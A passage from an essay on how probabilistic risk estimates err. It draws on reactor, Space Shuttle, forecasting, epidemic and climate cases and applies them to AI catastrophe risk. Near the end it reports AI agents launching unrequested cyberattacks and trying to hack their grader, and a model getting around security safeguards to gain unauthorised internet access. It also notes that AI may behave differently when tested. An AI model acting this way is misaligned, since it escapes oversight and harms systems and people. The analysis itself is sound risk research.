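No large commercial reactor had melted down by then, so nobody could check the total directly. The team had too few failure records from reactors, so it also used records from similar equipment elsewhere. In its history of the study, the NRC criticises the executive summary for presenting the low probabilities with a confidence that hid their uncertainty.

Critics attacked the numbers, and in 1977 the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were much too narrow.

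Some of the team's choices pushed the estimate up. For example, they gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Operators improvised in 1975 at Browns Ferry in Alabama, after a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire. The fire burned for seven hours and disabled safety systems, according to Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, but the reactors did not melt down.

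Other choices had pushed the estimate down. The reviewers thought the study handled common-cause failures poorly. These are failures in which a single event disables several pieces of equipment. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire, the chance is about eleven times as high.

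The reviewers thought the usual criticism about completeness was simplistic. They agreed that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense", but nobody had claimed to have covered every sequence. An analyst has to show that the missing sequences add only a little to the total risk. The reviewers counted an omission as significant if it would at least double that total.

The reviewers disagreed about whether the study passed this test. In the three years since it came out, nobody had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the risk. Reactors had also run for several hundred relevant reactor-years, long enough that early signs of any important kind of accident the team had missed might have appeared. Some members concluded that the missing sequences might multiply the total by a small factor, but not by ten. Some had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn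 up". One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

After the review, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. But EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, argued in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study was probably too pessimistic, and that if it was too optimistic, it was off by a factor of less than four.

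In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a valve that had stuck open, and much of the core melted. The operators misjudged what was happening because their instruments were inadequate, a factor that Rasmussen's team had not included when they estimated how often emergency cooling would fail. Wheatley and colleagues list a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open, as a forerunner of the accident. The reviewers who expected a warning before an accident were right, but they didn't recognise it when it came.

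The incomplete model was still useful. It had shown that small coolant leaks and human error were important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for not giving them enough priority in its research and regulation. Both problems later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Meltdowns and near misses since 1975

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) compares the study's estimate with the record up to the end of 2012. By then, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, with three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. That is four times the estimated rate. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the estimated rate. Benjamin and colleagues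 therefore put the true risk in 1975 at 4 to 10 times the estimate. They think only Fukushima came from a known risk. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk models did not yet cover.

Three accidents are a small sample, and even if the study's rate had been correct everywhere, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more by 2012. The study also covered only American reactors, and Chernobyl's design had weaknesses that modern reactors don't share. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, and counting each one separately makes the actual rate almost seven times the estimated one. The estimate was probably too low for the world as a whole, but we can't tell precisely by how much from this record.

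Near misses are far more common than meltdowns, so they provide more data. Since 1979, on the advice of Lewis's group, the NRC has searched incident reports for accident precursors. Its analysts take a real event, such as a loss of outside power while a backup generator is out of service, and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. They count the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

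According to Wheatley and colleagues, risk models had failed to capture 30% of the non-negligible precursors at American nuclear plants between 2000 and 2010. They take this figure from the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Sheron, 2010). The figure is a share of events, and the share of the risk could be very different. Suppose the models missed three of ten precursors. If those three each had a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the core and the other seven each had a chance of one in 100,000, the missed events would account for 4% of the total risk. If the two probabilities were swapped, they would account for 81%.

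A later review suggests that the models were not wildly wrong overall. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* adds up the probabilities of core damage for all 157 precursors from 2003 to 2012 and divides by the time the reactors ran. The result, on the order of one in 100,000 per reactor-year, has the same order of magnitude as the risk models' estimates. But the analysts also need a model to work out how close each event came to damaging the core, so this is not an independent check.

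The same review describes faults that would be easy to leave out of a model. In 27% of the precursors, a fault had existed for at least ten years, and 42% of those faults dated from the plant's construction. An analyst relying on the design documents would assume this equipment worked. People can also turn a minor fault into a dangerous one. In 2010, after an electrical fire at the Robinson plant in South Carolina, the crew tried to reset a relay before isolating the fault and started a second fire. The NRC's analysts thought that neither the fire nor the minor equipment failures should have been very dangerous alone, but that the operators' poor performance made the situation much riskier.

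### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost two Space Shuttles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Benjamin and colleagues list estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a single flight.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Company, 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
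| NASA, 1995, model of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| NASA, 1998, similar model | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, 2003 to 2010, full models | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Risk of the first flight, calculated in hindsight | 1 in 12 |

Opinions inside the programme differed even more. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which Feynman wrote for the Challenger investigation, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at around 1 in 100, and managers at around 1 in 100,000. Feynman points out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

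The hindsight figure comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011). The paper adapted NASA's most recent model, which reflected thirty years of flights and both accidents, to describe the Shuttle as it was on earlier flights. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the accidents made those causes obvious.

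Challenger broke up on the 25th shuttle flight. If the risk had been 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss would have been only 12%, so either NASA had been lucky or the hindsight figure is somewhat too high. At 1 in 35, that chance would have been 50%. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been 1 in 400.

Benjamin and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the risk a careful analyst could have calculated at the time. One of them took Hamlin's model and lowered the probabilities of the two accident causes to the values for the improved Shuttle, as though the accidents had never happened. The risk calculated in hindsight was about five times the risk in this altered model just before the 25th flight, and about three times before the 87th. These ratios are uncertain, since nobody made the lower estimates at the time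 and it is hard to reconstruct what an analyst would have thought without knowing about the accidents.

The rough estimate of 1983 was closer to the hindsight figure than NASA's far more detailed models of the 1990s were. The comparison isn't exact, because the Shuttle had changed in the meantime. But failure records can do better than such models because they include explosions whose causes nobody had thought of, whereas a model built from a list of causes includes only those on the list.

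### Why the models missed these causes

Before each accident, engineers knew about the hazard that caused it: the rubber seals in Challenger's booster rockets could fail in the cold, and foam from Columbia's fuel tank could damage the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call these risks underappreciated rather than unknown. NASA had become too confident after earlier successes, and nobody had properly tested the models of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions.

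Fault trees made the mistake easier to make. An analyst usually traces how one component depends on another, for example how an engine depends on a pump and the pump on its power supply. The wing did not depend on the foam that insulated the tank, but a piece of foam broke off during Columbia's launch and made a hole in the wing's front edge. Hot gas entered through the hole when the Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. Testing the tank and the wing separately was unlikely to reveal this danger, and test-flying the whole vehicle often enough to measure a small risk would have cost too much.

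In the 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon when it applied the foam, to comply with a federal directive unrelated to the flight itself. As a result, far more debris hit the Shuttle, and the total risk rose by about 80%.

Organisational causes are harder still to put into such a tree. Feynman describes how reviewers accepted a known risk because earlier flights had survived it, so the standards for approving a launch gradually slipped. Investigators of both accidents also blamed pressure to meet schedules and budgets. Such pressure can make a missed inspection, a poor repair and a hasty launch decision all more likely at once, even though they may sit on separate branches of the tree. Benjamin and colleagues cite a method for analysing human error in which a constant lack of time makes mistakes about five times as likely.

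In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) observe that the scenarios missing from risk models typically involve organisational problems or complicated interactions within the system. They propose a formula for adding unknown causes to a fault tree.

The records of other rockets fit the view that unlisted causes matter most when a technology is new and its makers are in a hurry. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 launch systems from 1957 to 1999. For the systems with at least five launches, 28% of the first five failed, compared with 7% of all launches in the long run. They then estimated the ratio of the total initial risk to the part from known causes. It was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers had developed in an extreme hurry, and about 3 for the American Atlas. For Delta it was about 1, because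 its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Most of these programmes had no risk model, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the ratios from how quickly failure rates fell.

### A list of a hundred inventions

Later readers can also check lists made by technology forecasters. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list includes pocket telephones and home computers, but also personal flying platforms and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

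For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel to score Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations, and the panel judged that fewer than half had arrived by 2000. But about 80% of their forecasts in computing and communications were right. Albright attributes this to steady trends in those fields that they could extrapolate, especially the falling cost of the underlying technology.

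A score like this measures wrong entries much better than missing ones. The panel could check whether each of the hundred entries had happened, but there was no agreed list of everything else that people invented between 1967 and 2000. If 45 entries came true, Kahn and Wiener would have the same accuracy score whether the period had 90 innovations of similar importance, of which they predicted half, or 450, of which they predicted a tenth.

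It is unclear how to count the innovations. The first entry on the list covers many uses of lasers, including communication, measurement and cutting. A generous judge could credit Kahn and Wiener with predicting the compact disc and laser eye surgery, though they described neither. An entry this broad omits little, but it gives little help in deciding what to prepare for. To measure omissions fairly, someone would have to draw up an independent list of important innovations, at a fixed level of detail, before looking at the forecasts.

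### Out of sight, out of mind

The reactor and rocket cases show that experts leave things out. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what someone else has left out. They used a fault tree of the reasons why a car won't start. It had six main branches, each with examples of specific faults, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

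One group of 93 people saw the full tree. Two other groups, of 29 and 26 people, saw trees from which the researchers had removed three branches without telling them. If people noticed the gaps, they would move the missing branches' share to "all other problems". In the table, a dash marks a branch that the group did not see.

| Branch | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
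| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *Share that "all other" should have received* | *7.8%* | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

The people who saw the first shortened tree gave "all other problems" 14%, when it should have received about 47%. Those who saw the second gave it 23% instead of 61%. Both groups spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. Professional car mechanics did not do much better, although they knew that cars have starters and ignition systems.

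Part of the effect may be reasonable. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might count a few of its faults under the battery, and anyone might assume that a researcher's tree includes the main causes. But a reader who makes the same assumption about an incomplete risk model will give too little weight to the dangers it leaves out.

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo repeated the experiment with hospitality managers for *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), using a tree of reasons why a restaurant might fail. The managers also gave too little to "all other" when branches were missing. The bias shrank but did not disappear when they had to think of more causes themselves before making their estimates. An AI risk analyst could borrow this remedy by asking people to name further routes to catastrophe before they estimate the residual. It would help only with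 causes that people can think of when prompted, such as the ignition system in the mechanics' case. Prompting people in 1967 would not have produced a complete list of the next thirty years' inventions.

### Why describing the parts raises the total

Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people blamed a set of faults for more of the failures when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general account of such effects, which they called support theory (1994). It says that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

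P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A), the support for A, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when a person reads the description of A. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Listing the ways an event could happen reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students put the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes into accidents, murders and other unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%. The answers for the six separate causes add up to 126%.

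Support theory also fits the car experiment. On the full tree, the battery, fuel and other engine branches together received about 53 points out of 100, and everything else received 47. Suppose the support for those three branches stayed at 53 when the other listed branches were removed. "All other problems" would then need a support of only about 9 to get the 14% that people gave it, since 9 / (9 + 53) is roughly 14%. That is barely more than the 8 points it received on the full tree, even though it now covered all the causes that had received 47 points there.

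Adding a cause to a story can also make people judge it more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The second event is a special case of the first, yet the forecasters' typical estimate for it was about three times as high.

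Omission and detail therefore bias estimates in opposite directions. If an analyst leaves out a route to catastrophe, people who use the list will probably underestimate the total risk. If the analyst divides the routes into many vivid scenarios and asks for a probability for each, the sum will probably be too high. The University of Queensland survey asked about 24 AI risks separately, so its results could be biased upward even if every expert answered honestly. A detailed list of ways governments might stop a dangerous AI system likewise makes safety seem more likely.

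Adding steps to a chain like Carlsmith's can push the estimate down, whereas adding alternative causes can push it up, because their probabilities are summed. We have no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, since their sizes depend on how the analyst divided the problem. Analysts can check for this by asking one group for the probability of the whole event and another for the probabilities of its parts. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the difference shows how much the wording matters.

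Engineers avoid some of this when they have failure records, but AI risk models rest mostly on judgement and can suffer from both biases.

### How far reactors and rockets resemble AI

If Carlsmith's 5% estimate were too low by the same factor as the reactor estimate, perhaps 4 to 10, the corrected figure would be between 20% and 50%. He allowed only one or two percentage points for missing routes, which multiplies his estimate by no more than 1.4.

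The comparison is a reason to doubt such a small allowance, but it can't justify the larger factor. Carlsmith's premises are much broader than the entries in a reactor model. His fifth premise, that humanity permanently loses power after the first major damage, covers every way that could happen, including ways he has never thought of. Missing some of them will make his judgement less reliable, but it need not make it too low. A multiplier also makes no sense for someone who already gives a high estimate, since four times Soares's 69% is 276%.

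The risk models for reactors and the Shuttle are also not a random sample. Analysts reexamined them so carefully because there had been accidents, and they are less likely to study a system whose engineers overestimated the risk. The ratio of about 1 for Delta shows that large omissions are not inevitable.

AI shares some features with the worst cases. The technology is new, companies are in a hurry, and a system can affect software and organisations that its developer never planned for. In other respects it is harder to model than a rocket. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a rocket typically halved over about 40 flights, because engineers corrected each cause of failure as soon as it appeared. AI companies can also learn from small failures, but they replace their systems within months, and a correction for one may not work on the next. After a catastrophe that permanently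 ended human control, people could not make such corrections. An AI system, unlike a valve, may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Analysts who model reactor risk mostly list ways for things to go wrong, so an omission usually makes their estimate too low. But they also leave out things people do to prevent accidents. In 2012, a design flaw at the Byron plant in Illinois left one reactor's safety equipment without usable power, and the operators worked out the problem and restored power within eight minutes. A model that omitted the flaw would have understated the danger, but adding only the flaw would have overstated it, because the model would still have left out the operators' response. Byron's operators had procedures, training and a backup generator. In an AI emergency, much of their role would fall to companies and governments that have never dealt with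 such an emergency.

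## How society's responses change the risk being estimated

When companies and governments respond to a dangerous AI system, they also change the systems that come after it, whereas the reactor at Byron kept the same design while operators restored its power. An AI incident may lead a company to delay its next model, or a government to require outside tests. Either response affects how capable the next systems are and how well people can control them, which in turn affects the chance of another incident.

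Leaving this feedback out can change an estimate a lot. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% in the first year and doubles every year after that, which adds up to 28% over five years. Now suppose the technical forecast is the same, but a frightening, survivable incident may also occur in any year, after which governments hold the annual risk at that year's level. The five-year risk is then 16% if the chance of such an incident is 25% a year, and 9.5% if it is 50%.

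### Putting responses into a model

In a Bayesian network, an analyst has to represent this feedback by copying the variables for each period. A simple network might have three yes-or-no variables: whether AI progress is fast, whether a serious incident happens, and whether governments restrict development. If progress affects incidents and incidents affect restrictions, but nothing feeds back, the network requires five probabilities.

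To add feedback, the analyst can ask the three questions again every six months for five years. After the first half-year, progress depends on progress and restrictions in the previous half-year, incidents depend on current progress and previous restrictions, and restrictions depend on current incidents and previous restrictions. Each half-year after the first needs 12 numbers, and the whole network needs 113. If the same 12 apply each time, 17 numbers are enough, but this assumes that people react to a fifth incident as they did to a second. They might instead get used to incidents or lose patience.

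A response function replaces some of these numbers with a rule, such as "every serious incident raises the chance of new restrictions by ten percentage points". The rule is shorter than a table, but the ten points and the assumption that each incident adds the same amount are still guesses.

Most current AI risk models leave out society's responses. Jackson and colleagues describe them as snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence, although attackers and defenders adjust to each other within hours during an attack and from month to month afterwards. They think modellers could include these adjustments, but that this would require many more parameters and add much more uncertainty. Modellers could also simulate each attacker and defender separately, or keep the simple models and replace them often. Participants in their workshop worried that the field has too few resources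 to keep up with new risks.

### Forecasts that change their own target

People can also respond to the estimate itself. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can cause the behaviour that proves it wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate from there.

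Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if nobody is worried, and every percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that remove half a point of risk. If the published forecast is f, the true risk is 0.20 − 0.5f. A forecaster who publishes 20% brings the risk down to 10%, so the forecast is too high. Publishing 10% leaves the risk at 15%, so that forecast is too low. The only forecast that remains correct after publication solves

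f = 0.20 − 0.5f,

which gives f = 0.20 / 1.5, or about 13%.

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed when there must be a forecast that stays correct after people respond to its publication. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes their model as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast, p is what then happens, and R describes how people respond. A correct public forecast exists if R is bounded and continuous, which roughly means that the result stays within fixed limits and a small change in the forecast never makes it jump.

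Society's response to a forecast can change the true risk. If the true risk never jumps as the forecast rises, at least one forecast must equal the risk that results from it, because the true risk can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%.

The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster could keep correcting a forecast until it stopped changing. This works in the example above, where the forecasts run 20%, 10%, 15%, 12.5%, 13.75% and approach 13.3%. But Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood them, because their theorem doesn't depend on the corrections converging. If people respond more strongly, so that the true risk is 0.30 − 1.5f, the correct forecast is 12%. But a forecaster who starts at 10% and keeps correcting will publish 15%, 7.5%, 18.75% and 1.9%, moving further from the correct forecast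 each time.

That forecaster would have to know R in advance. As Palacio-Vera points out, this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. In the first example, if people half believe the forecast and take half as many precautions, the correct number is 16% instead of 13%.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits. Customers in a bank run are trackers, as are AI companies that hurry because they expect their rivals to hurry. Suppose everyone stays calm if the forecast is below 10%, and the risk stays at 5%. If the forecast is higher, companies conclude that powerful AI is close and start a race that raises the risk to 30%.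 Both 5% and 30% are then correct forecasts, and evidence about the technology cannot show which one to publish.

### When no published number is correct

Suppose instead that the government acts only if the forecast is 10% or more, and that its action cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 10% leaves the risk at 20% and any forecast of 10% or more reduces it to 2%. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem doesn't apply because the risk jumps at the threshold. Such failures aren't limited to governments with fixed triggers. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

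Perdomo proves that forecasters can match the average risk despite the jump by choosing their forecasts partly at random. If the government faced many such decisions, a forecaster could publish 10% in about 56% of cases and 9.9% in the rest. The average forecast and the average risk would then both be about 10%. The theorem holds for any response, continuous or not, and Perdomo gives an efficient way to find such forecasts from data without knowing R.

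But he also shows that they can be very poor forecasts, as this example illustrates. A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The random forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.09. Always publishing 10% would overstate the risk every time, since the risk would be 2%, but the average error would be only 0.026 and there would be a fifth as many catastrophes. A forecaster therefore gains more accuracy by making the outcome more predictable than by reporting the risk honestly. If the forecaster does this openly, the public may also lose trust in the forecasts and stop responding to them.

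There is no long run of AI catastrophes to average over. A more useful solution is to admit that nobody knows exactly where the government's threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 15%, the chance of action rises smoothly with the forecast, and a forecast of 10.4% matches the risk it produces. This figure reasonably summarizes the forecaster's uncertainty, even though the risk will end up at either 2% or 20%.

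How much a forecast changes the risk it estimates depends on who publishes it. If each percentage point in a blogger's estimate lowers a 20% risk by a hundredth of a point, the correct forecast is 19.8%, and the effect is negligible compared with the other uncertainties. The effect could be large for an official estimate used to decide whether a company may train its next model.

### Risk compared with what?

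The asteroid calculation gives how often large asteroids would hit Earth if nobody tried to deflect them. An analyst can then adjust for the chance of deflection. The order matters because if people were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the overall risk would be close to zero, and someone might wrongly conclude that a deflection programme was unnecessary.

An estimate of AI risk can't exclude all human action, because people build the AI. It is also hard to separate making AI more capable from making it safer, because developers make systems more controllable as part of building them. Few customers want a coding agent that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files, so the same training can be both product development and safety work. In the University of Queensland survey, experts estimated the risks if nobody acts to reduce them. One expert might have counted ordinary product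 testing as such an action while another took it for granted, in which case they were estimating the risk under different conditions.

Probabilities of AI catastrophe can be useful even without a baseline in which nobody does anything, because an analyst can use them to compare two policies. For example, the analyst could estimate the risk under today's laws, and again under the same laws plus a compulsory delay before companies use new models in research. A government deciding on the delay mainly needs the difference between the two estimates.

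Comparing futures with and without government action can give a misleading estimate of the effect of that action, because governments are more likely to act when the risk is high. Suppose half of futures are alarming, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if governments don't act, and half are calm, with a 2% risk. Governments act in 90% of the alarming futures and 10% of the calm ones, and acting always halves the risk. Catastrophe then happens in 9.1% of the futures with government action and 3.8% of those without it. Someone who compared these two figures would think that action more than doubles the risk. To find a policy's effect, the analyst has to compare futures that are identical except for whether governments adopt it.

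Anthropic's Dario Amodei centres his case for regulation on the claim that the risk depends on human choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He has also put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These positions are compatible if his number averages over the choices he thinks people might make, but he would then have to change it whenever people's behaviour surprised him.

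### How epidemic modellers handled human behaviour

Epidemic modellers face the same feedback, since people stay at home when cases rise and go out again when they fall. From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub brought together several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. In most rounds it asked them what would happen in only four scenarios, which combined a high or low value for each of two uncertain factors.

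Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, checked whether what happened fell between the values the scenarios assumed. If one scenario assumed that 70% of people would get vaccinated and another assumed 80%, any actual figure in between counted as a success. They could check 19 of the 28 assumptions from the 14 public rounds, and 14 of those 19 succeeded.

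All five failures were about vaccination, as a count of their results shows.

| Assumption | Checked | Bracketed what happened |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would get vaccinated | 11 | 6 |
| How easily variants would spread | 5 | 5 |
| How severe variants would be | 2 | 2 |
| How fast immunity would fade | 1 | 1 |

Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check another three assumptions, which concerned measures such as distancing and closures. Among the assumptions they could check, the Hub did worst on those about human behaviour. The comparison makes the biological assumptions look somewhat better than they were, because the Hub often made them after a variant had appeared abroad, and published estimates of a variant's properties are themselves uncertain.

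Biology still caused the largest surprises. Variants that the scenarios had not anticipated disrupted 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Hub cancelled another round before publication because Omicron had already made it obsolete.

In two rounds, the Hub's assumptions correctly bracketed how easily the Delta variant would spread, but its projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues say the likely causes include people's changing behaviour during the quiet early summer and vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast. The Hub did much better on the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was relatively stable and early data were available from South Africa.

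Combining the teams' models improved the projections. When the assumptions were close to reality, the Hub's 95% ranges contained about 79% of the observed case numbers, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. The combined projections also performed better than assuming that cases would stay at their current level. But warnings matter most when cases, admissions or deaths are rising, and the combined projections correctly identified only 24% of those periods.

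The Hub had weekly data and could publish new scenarios every month or two. An estimate of AI catastrophe by 2050 needs assumptions about governments and companies that hold for more than twenty years, without regular data on outcomes to correct them.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued about whether to assign probabilities to human responses. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions over the coming century. None of the scenarios included new climate policies, and the IPCC declined to say which were more likely.

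The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a danger is, and that without expert estimates they would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on future human choices, so scientists can't estimate their probabilities as they would for repeated physical events.

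As Schneider predicted, leaving out the probabilities did not stop people from assuming them. Many later studies treated a scenario with very high emissions, known as RCP8.5, as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that this presented an increasingly implausible worst case as the most likely outcome. Grübler and Nakićenović's objection still applies, however, because any probability assigned to the scenarios would have been a judgement about politics and technology rather than a result of climate physics.

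Climate models can predict warming well when given the right emissions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 old projections with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and the count rose to 14 after correcting for differences between the assumed and actual greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. An AI analyst can similarly separate a technical forecast from assumptions about policy, but has no equivalent of climate physics to rely on once the policy is fixed.

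### The responses of 2026

During 2026, AI companies and the US government responded to both faster progress and incidents. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. Progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

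The same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The auditors will reduce the risk only if they find serious faults and the companies fix them, so it is too early to say what the accord has achieved.

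At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. An analyst therefore couldn't simply model the delay as caused by incidents, though the OpenAI incident had helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down.

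The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much such measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the medians below. A waiting period is the time a company must wait after developing a model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day period, and Amodei wants a law that starts at 60 to 90 days.

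| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By comparison, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so better algorithms can make up for most of the lost time. A waiting period has a larger effect because it keeps the newest models out of that research and applies again to each new model. The estimates for the longer period rest on the generous assumption that it covers every small improvement.

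Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with dangerous capabilities arriving only two or three days later, because a six-week delay can erase much of one company's lead while hardly changing when the technology arrives, especially if its rivals carry on.

The estimate of two or three days counts only lost time, so it doesn't measure how much safer the delay makes anyone. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let thieves copy its model, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. On the other hand, Amodei thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and three days is less than 1% of a year.

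Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and what the Chinese government would do, and the AI Futures Project's model doesn't estimate either.

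### What earlier scenarios expected

The *AI 2027* scenario did anticipate that evidence of a misaligned system would lead to calls for a slowdown. In the story, a memo leaked in October 2027 reveals that the leading company's most advanced AI may be working against its makers. The public is outraged, and the government joins the company in a committee to oversee the system. The story has two endings, one in which the committee continues the race and another in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

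The real responses began about a year earlier than in the scenario. Two companies voluntarily delayed training, and one of their chief executives publicly asked for laws to restrain his own industry. The scenario was right in its general idea but wrong about who would act first.

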